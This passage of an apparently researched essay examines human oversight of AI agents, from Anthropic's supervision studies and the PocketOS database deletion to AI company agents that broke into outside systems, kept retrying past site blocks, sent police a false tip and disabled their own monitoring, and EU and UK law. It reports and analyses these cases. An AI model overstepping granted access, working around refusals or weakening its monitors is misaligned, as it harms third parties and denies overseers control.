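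The same analysis found that sessions succeeded more often when users understood the subject of the task. An AI model rated this understanding, which is different from knowing how to code. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert even if they have never programmed. Among comparable sessions, those with novices reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs.

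People can apparently direct work they could not do themselves, provided they know what the result should look like. The finance director in the payments example would therefore be better able to govern an agent that pays invoices than one that rewrites the company's software, even if she can do neither job by hand. This evidence is limited because the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user who gave clear instructions may have scored well on both. Success is also an incomplete measure of control, since a session can produce working code and still expose a password.

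### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision changes with experience. Manual approval was still the default, but users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run without approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

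Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary (on the loop). The company argues that the ability to intervene at the right moment is what matters, and it advises policymakers not to require approval of every action.

That interpretation is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if experienced users were no more attentive than less experienced ones. Someone who approves every action can refuse one, so they have little reason to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, they have to interrupt to object. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

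In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

An interruption also depends on somebody watching at the right time. The median turn is short enough to watch, at about 45 seconds. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, beyond the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited. Even while someone is watching, a deletion can finish before they have read the command.

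People also appear to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic studied agents that customers had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. But as with a robotaxi's questions to remote staff, this helps only when the software detects that it is uncertain.

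Only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). That is few enough for people to approve each one beforehand if the software could reliably identify them.

### Managing agents as a job

Anthropic's staff use agents heavily, so their experience may indicate what other companies can expect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It describes human attention as the bottleneck. Employees respond with "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that make agents' work visible.

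According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. This share does not measure how many hours people spent. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the share was highest, at 29%, among staff who run the company's infrastructure. Some employees have also given part of this work to agents, including one that sorts other agents' requests for attention.

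Sessions spent 80% of their elapsed time waiting for a person. Unlike a robotaxi stopped at an intersection, a waiting coding agent doesn't block anyone's way, so the delay reduces the company's output but doesn't affect safety. It does give the company a reason to make human checks shorter and less frequent. The agents' requests are also hard to rank. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial matters as urgently as with serious ones, like a child who sounds as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about bleeding.

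Programmers cannot read everything that coding agents produce. Hochstein reports an estimate that a person in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output, more than the 168 hours in a week. Reading for 40 hours would cover 9% of it, and reading for five hours about 1%. These figures overstate the task, because much of the output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but a person or some software then has to choose what people will see.

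People who supervise coding agents may also lose the skills they need to do it, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. Anthropic (2025) calls this the "paradox of supervision". It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay in practice, while others thought they would never need the old skills again. These findings are self-reported, and the responses were not anonymous.

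Hiring may have a larger effect in the long run. Since early 2025, the share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, as managers have put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as juniors somewhere.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the same operation deleted the backups stored with the database.

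Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated the deletion as a step towards fixing it. It found an access token on the user's computer. Such a token lets software act on someone's account, and the agent used it to instruct Railway to delete the storage volume that held the database.

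Two earlier decisions made this possible. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Deletion instructions sent directly by software took effect immediately, whereas anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had designed the direct route for scripts, which run commands people have written in advance.

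Crane notified Railway within ten minutes, so the detection delay was short. It made no difference to whether the deletion could be stopped. If *t*₁ is the detection delay, *t*₂ the time needed to respond and *W* the period in which someone can undo the action, people can reverse the mistake only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < *W*.

*W* was 48 hours for deletions made on the website but zero for the deletion the agent sent. PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions sent by software could also be undone for 48 hours.

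A person approving each command might well have approved this one. It contained the word "volumeDelete", but identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers that did not indicate a live database, and Anthropic's testers had approved most commands that were clearly dangerous. Approving a plan would probably not have helped either, because the deletion was not part of the original task. Anthropic's automated check has rules against searching for stray credentials and against making irreversible deletions that the user has not authorised, so it could have stopped the agent at either step. However, the check is part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was using Cursor.

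An access token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would have worked whatever the agent did, without anyone having to recognise a bad command in time. Both are decisions for the governance layer, like the limits a trading firm sets outside its algorithms.

Deciding who should answer for the deletion is harder. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and an industry that in his view markets safety faster than it delivers it. Railway concedes that its process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Whoever created the token was responsible for the account but may not have realised what the token allowed. Railway knew what the token allowed but had not planned for an agent that would find it and use it for something else. Like the engineer and the director in the payments example, each had part of the knowledge and responsibility that the tracing condition requires.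 The agent cannot answer for the deletion either, despite the written "confession" in Crane's title, because software cannot bear the consequences of a mistake.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, although people in its own experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if developers reviewing a few important changes to their own systems judge them much better than testers do in the middle of a long session. This is likely, but Anthropic has not measured it. Testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which suggests that seeing fewer prompts is not enough. Reviewers would also need to see which database a command affects and whether a recent backup exists. The advice cannot help when nobody expects a high-stakes change, as at PocketOS.

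### Who controls the check

Companies that supply coding agents increasingly also supply the system that approves the agents' actions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how OpenAI's Codex can pass final approval to a separate reviewer agent. In Claude Code, a classifier checks the agent's actions. Users write some of the rules, and a company's administrators can turn the check off for everyone in the company. But Anthropic trains both the agent and the classifier, writes the instructions for interpreting consent, and chose the default for users who had not set their own.

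Auto mode overrides some of the users' own decisions. It suspends their broadest permissions, such as a rule that lets any Python program run, because the commands they allow would otherwise bypass the classifier. Users still have the final choice, since they can restore these permissions by switching back to manual mode.

The check does well on timely intervention because it acts before a command runs. It tracks the user's reasons better than someone who approves everything, but less well when the user hasn't said clearly what they agree to. Awareness is the larger difficulty. Users learn about the commands the check blocks, which can be useful, and the payroll company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. But nobody is notified when the check wrongly allows a command, and an instruction that wrongly defines consent could produce the same mistake for thousands of customers.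 A company could review a random sample of allowed commands, as the finance director's staff do with payments, but it would have to look carefully to find mistakes that people usually miss.

Outsiders may soon be able to see more of how well people oversee agents inside Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on this, and the company plans to let independent evaluators verify such figures. Customers would benefit from similar evidence about the check they rely on, above all how often it misses real mistakes.

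A customer can fairly be held responsible for the access it gives an agent, the systems it lets the agent change and the backups it keeps. It has much less control over how the classifier interprets "clean up". If the classifier wrongly treats those words as permission for a destructive command, the developer who typed them could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame even though only Anthropic can correct the instructions that every customer shares.

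## AI companies' own agents: how long it took people to notice

Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models, write the instructions for their tests and keep records of what their agents do. Their staff should therefore be better placed than any customer to notice when an agent goes wrong. In 2026 both companies disclosed that agents they were testing or using internally had acted on outsiders' websites and systems in ways nobody intended. In several cases, staff learned of this only weeks or months later.

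### A Medicare portal and a murder tip

On 18 June, OpenAI's research team used an internal model as an agent to research public spending on medicines. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a government website repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent kept trying and gained unauthorised access to non-public files. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI first told the government on 10 September, 84 days later, in an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia, which runs the site, took another five days to report it to the national cyber security centre. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on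 22 September.

On 18 July, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model submitted, in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic found the message in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

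The table adds two break-ins that happened while the companies were testing their models' hacking skills.

| What the agent did | When it acted | When the company learned | When the affected party learned | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model entered an outside system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | Anthropic searched 481 million records for similar cases |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | The government closed the portal and moved the data |
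| An OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face | July | About a week later | Before OpenAI did | Others contained the attack and alerted the FBI |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |

The report of a week's delay in the Hugging Face case comes from people familiar with the investigation, whom iTnews quotes in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

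The time before an affected party hears from the company is the sum of two delays,

*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂,

where *t*₁ is the detection delay and *t*₂ the time the company takes to pass on what it knows. In Philadelphia, *t*₁ was 72 days and *t*₂ was nine, so nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for 89% of the 81 days. The 84 days in the Medicare case do not separate the two. If OpenAI discovered the breach in early September, its monitoring was slow. If it discovered the breach in June, its staff knew and waited.

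In another case, the problem does seem to have been waiting to disclose an incident. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees acknowledged they had known for weeks. Better monitoring would not shorten a delay between knowing about an incident and disclosing it. In September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents. The same month it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

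### Why nobody noticed sooner

Citigroup's trader knew what position to expect and noticed the mistaken order in about ten minutes. The founder of PocketOS needed the data in his deleted database and reported the loss just as quickly. But nobody at Anthropic was waiting for the result of an example task on a random web page. The police could not complain because their website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This kept the tip from misleading detectives, but it also removed the best chance that an outsider would notice.

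The company then has to find the incident in its own enormous collection of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for break-ins. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July, but the search had left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained the break-in from January, which was at least six months old by then.

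Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken 77 people a year, too long to be useful. Reading a random sample, as the finance director's staff do with payments, would not have worked either, because serious incidents are so rare. Someone who read a random 1% of all 481 million transcripts and missed nothing in them would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the four break-ins.

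The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how much the search misses. A search that missed half of all break-ins would still find all four about 6% of the time. Its designers also knew what these four looked like, so it may be less good at finding break-ins that look different. Because Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, it may have shared some of their misjudgements about what is acceptable.

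Anthropic published this result 19 days before it found the false tip. The two are consistent, since the tip was much less serious than a break-in, but they show that a company can search its records thoroughly for one kind of misconduct and still not know about another. Some agents have also made detection harder. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring.

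### What worked once people knew

The companies could act quickly after they discovered a problem. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like disconnecting a trading system from the market, this can stop the problem before anyone understands the fault. Anthropic intends to keep the restriction until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Waymo's managers, by contrast, twice returned their cars to the freeways relying on a fix that proved inadequate. Anthropic's restriction may, however, mean that its tests reveal less about how agents behave on the live web.

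Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the earlier break-ins, Anthropic also paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and temporarily stopped some training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It detects the behaviour it recognises within moments, where detection previously took months.

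It would probably not have caught the false tip, though, because that agent was supposed to be online. The people who set up the test had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not ruled out submitting forms. The rule, which was written in the governance layer, left that gap and also left the model to decide what "destructive" meant. A block on form submissions in the software itself, the kind of limit IMDA recommends, would have stopped the tip however the model understood the word.

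### How officials and companies judged the incidents

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also said, according to Fortune, that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, objected to OpenAI's delay and its use of a public mailbox. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had seen only aggregated statistics, and no individual's medical data.

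Marles's two judgements are compatible. The harm was small because of what the files happened to contain, and OpenAI's monitoring had no influence on that. If the agent had reached patients' records instead, the government would still have been unaware of it for 84 days. Australian agencies also have to explain why they did not detect the breach before OpenAI reported it. The government's inquiry will examine that failure and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

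The companies put more weight on how little harm resulted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the false tip, describes several kinds of misconduct, some of it on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges the real-world impact "minimal" and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. It notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task, and is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle fails the tracking test, because the refusal is one of the human reasons it should respond to.

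Anthropic's account partly excuses the break-ins. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 an edited version of one transcript, with stronger signs that the systems it could reach were real. The model continued to take offensive steps, even though it recognised that they were now more likely to cause real harm. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during ordinary research. Although it was a different company's model, the case suggests that such break-ins are not limited to hacking tests.

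OpenAI said of the Australian incident that "our models took actions we did not intend". That may be true, but a company is also responsible for what it fails to prevent or notice. A comment in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026), on an earlier OpenAI incident, warns against using "The AI went rogue" to shift responsibility away from institutions. In the incidents here, one company trained the model, gave it the task and held the logs, whereas in the PocketOS case four parties each had part of the knowledge and the power. The one exception is the outside partner that built Anthropic's hacking tests. So it is fairly clear which organisation is responsible, even though its staff were poorly aware of what the model was doing.

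### Naming a safety lead

Once an agent has submitted a form or opened a file, a rule can only limit further damage. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that instructions can change what agents do before that point. In the experiment, single agents and teams of agents worked on the same jobs. In one job, they built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had a project manager and eight programmers, all of them AI agents running on the same Claude model.

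The researchers set two goals that no software could meet at once. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, when treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The budget would pay for treating only 14 people, so the agents had to choose between patients' lives and the budget.

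Teams usually chose worse than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when one agent did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only one point with Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for each person in a group leaving a problem to the others. Programmer agents in teams kept to their own part of the software, tested the whole less often, and were less likely to fix it when they found that it was missing sepsis cases.

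The researchers then checked how much of each arrangement's advantage disappeared once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, found harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours explain a share (*M*₀ − *M*₃)/*M*₀ of the advantage, where *M*₀ is the advantage before this adjustment and *M*₃ is the advantage after it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (*M*₀) | After the adjustment (*M*₃) | Share explained |
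|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. It barely affected how often agents tested the system, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions more cautious. Teams reliably returned to the level of a single agent only when they had both the safety lead and the document. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably achieve this, even when the reviewers were told to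 look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Similarly, Knight Capital emailed warnings to a group of staff, and nobody acted on them.

The results were less clear for a second job, building software that recommends news articles. The combination worked best there too, but for one of the five models it closed only part of the gap, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. In a third set of tests, where teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical ratings of work by the older Claude Opus 4.1. All the models were Anthropic's.

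AI agents filled every role in these teams, including the safety lead and the coordinator that wrote the specification. People only wrote the instructions that created the roles, as someone in the governance layer would. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can improve agents' decisions through such instructions, without reviewing each decision. It does not show that a human safety lead would do as well, since a person could not read everything eight agents produce.

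It also did not measure how soon any person learned of a problem. An AI safety lead might have spotted the false murder tip within seconds, but Anthropic's staff would still have needed to hear about it before calling the police. The lead might also have seen nothing wrong, because it would have had the same instructions, which did not forbid submitting forms. A company that relies on such a lead needs a named person to receive its warnings and a way to find out what it has missed.

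## The law: a person for each decision or an institution that answers for the system

Lawmakers have two main ways to keep people responsible for automated decisions. They can require a person to take part in each decision that seriously affects someone, or place duties on the organisations that build and run a system and leave most individual decisions to the software. The European Union does both, in separate laws that can apply to the same employer. Suppose a company's AI agent reads 2,000 job applications and invites 200 people to interview. The head of recruitment sets the criteria, reads weekly totals and checks a sample of the rejections, so she is over the loop.

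### A person for each decision

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

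Unless an exception applies, the head of recruitment cannot satisfy Article 22 just by governing the agent well. Having a clerk click "confirm" on all 1,800 rejections would not be enough either, because European data protection authorities say in their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

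Organisations can also share a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA would not explain her score in detail, arguing that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 would have protected her from neither company. SCHUFA could explain the score but had not refused the loan, and the lender might have had a person sign the refusal without being able to explain the score. By the same reasoning, if recruiters almost always follow an agent's ranking of applicants, the ranking may be the decision even though a recruiter approves it.

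Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The head of recruitment's involvement would probably not count as meaningful, because she chose the criteria but took no part in deciding about any particular applicant.

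But failing it matters less than in the EU. British organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. An employer can therefore set the rules and leave individual decisions to the system, provided it tells applicants that no person made those decisions and gives them a way to reach someone who can change the outcome.

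### Duties attached to the system

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

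Adding a reviewer does not free a company from these duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reports that draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a system used for hiring as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in its decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act gives companies no reason to add a token reviewer.

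The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If an employer installs a hiring agent in November 2027 and later replaces its language model, the exemption will end if the replacement counts as a significant change.

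The same amendments weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures that support "AI literacy", but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is not binding and covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission is to issue separate guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. According to the draft, not every automated decision-making system counts as AI under the Act, and many systems that act without approval fall outside both laws.

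| Decision, if it arose in the EU | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting job applicants | Applies if no person is meaningfully involved | Apply |
| Raising welfare debts by averaging income, as in Robodebt | Applies, though a law could authorise it | Do not apply, because software that only follows rules people wrote is not AI under the Act |
| Paying suppliers, trading shares or changing code | Usually does not apply, because the decision is not about a person | Usually do not apply, because these uses are not on the high-risk list |
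| Driving a robotaxi | Does not apply | Do not apply directly, because vehicle law covers it |
| Choosing military targets | Does not apply | Do not apply, because the Act excludes military uses |

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system's design must give the people who oversee it. The head of recruitment has some of them.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Could someone over the loop do this? |
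|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Partly. Totals can show that the agent has begun rejecting most women, but not that it misread one person's qualifications |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Yes, but awareness may not prevent it |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Only for the applications in her sample |
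| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can stop using it at any time, but can reverse a rejection only if she learns of it before someone else gets the job |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, because hiring can usually pause for a day |

Whether this is enough depends on how one reads Article 14. It says overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things, not that they must do them for every decision. Lawmakers explicitly required approval of individual decisions in Article 14(5), which generally bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The contrast suggests that someone over the loop can satisfy Article 14 for most other systems, but the coming guidelines or a court could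 take a stricter view.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that these abilities are realistic for AI agents. They argue that a kill switch works only if people can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent enters new situations. Rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state, and some actions cannot be undone. They also consider it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time. Effective oversight may cost so much that there is no longer a reason to use an agent.

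Their point about kill switches is strongest for automatic ones. A person can press a stop button after seeing something nobody predicted, though noticing it in time is harder. Knight Capital's staff could have done this if the firm had given them clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. Their point about rollback is more serious for people who govern from above, because they often learn of a mistake only after the agent has acted. For irreversible actions, the law would have to require either prior approval or a built-in delay.

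Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the two articles. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but in their reading deployers are not clearly required to carry those measures out. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, points out that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for implementing the provider's measures. That wording seems to assume that deployers will implement them, which weakens the claim of a gap but doesn't disprove it. An employer that names a trained overseer for the hiring agent but gives her no time to look at anything breaks the law only if deployers must carry out the measures.

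### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and the manuals for two controversial risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green uses "oversight" to mean a person in the loop judging a particular output when the algorithm produces it. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot do this reliably, whatever wording a law uses.

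A ban on solely automated decisions covers few of the cases that cause public concern, because in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already. Giving that person real discretion does not solve the problem either. London police who tested live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often disagree with risk scores, but many override recommendations to release a defendant, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

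Under the policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, reviewers should broadly be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and think for themselves, though the policies do not define the term precisely. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which people kept relying on automation even after training and explicit instructions to check it. Some evidence counts against his view, since staff who used a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

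Some simple arithmetic shows why even a fairly good reviewer can make matters worse. Suppose each decision has two possible outcomes. Let *w* be the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer overturns a wrong one, and *q* the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct one. The change in the share of correct decisions is

*G* = *w* × *d* − (1 − *w*) × *q*.

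The table uses an invented reviewer who overturns half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones.

| Share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong | Corrected, per 10,000 | Spoiled, per 10,000 | Net change | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 400 | +600 | 14% |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | +50 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 250 | 475 | −225 | 7.3% |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | −445 | 5.5% |

This reviewer reduces accuracy once the algorithm is wrong in fewer than about 9% of cases. The disagreement rate alone would not reveal this, because the reviewer who slightly improves decisions and the one who worsens them overturn the algorithm at similar rates (9.5% and 7.3%). Yet some of the guidance Green criticises treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree more.

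The right to human intervention may improve accuracy where reviewing every decision would not, because people are more likely to contest decisions that are wrong. If 40% of contested decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 2,000 in every 10,000 and wrongly overturn 300. A reviewer who overturned wrong and correct decisions equally often would help only if more than half of the contested ones were wrong. Green objects that reviewers judge algorithms badly and that the right puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. Review on request does nothing for people who never complain.

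Green also objects that requiring a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

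Reviewers also shield the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had decided to use the system. Green would blame those leaders and the suppliers, citing Elish's work on moral crumple zones.

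### Making the institution prove its case

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for a high-stakes decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little judgement mostly by itself, but the agency should not use an untrustworthy one at all for decisions that need a lot. In cases between these two, people would keep making the decisions, and the agency could use the algorithm to help them only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

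If the agency wanted a person to oversee the algorithm, it would also have to test that oversight. Green suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers, then with the professionals who will do the job, and continued monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would review the agency's case and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

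This supports control from the governance layer, because it makes the people who choose and limit a system answer for it. Green also warns that too much human involvement can make some decisions worse. But he sets a higher standard than most supporters have met. Before the hiring agent rejected anyone, the head of recruitment would have to show that choosing whom to interview needs little individual judgement, that the agent recognises good applicants, and that her sampling finds its mistakes. She could test part of this by interviewing 50 randomly chosen applicants whom the agent would have rejected. McKinsey's figures on savings would not help her, but Anthropic's comparison of human testers with its automated check is close to the evidence Green wants.

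Green asks for evidence that reviewers are effective but offers little evidence that institutional review works better, and he acknowledges that getting the public to take part effectively is an unsolved problem. Dishonest officials can also write a justification, as those who misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt did, so his proposal needs an approving body that can examine the system for itself. Private employers have no elected council to approve their systems, so an outside auditor or regulator would have to do it.

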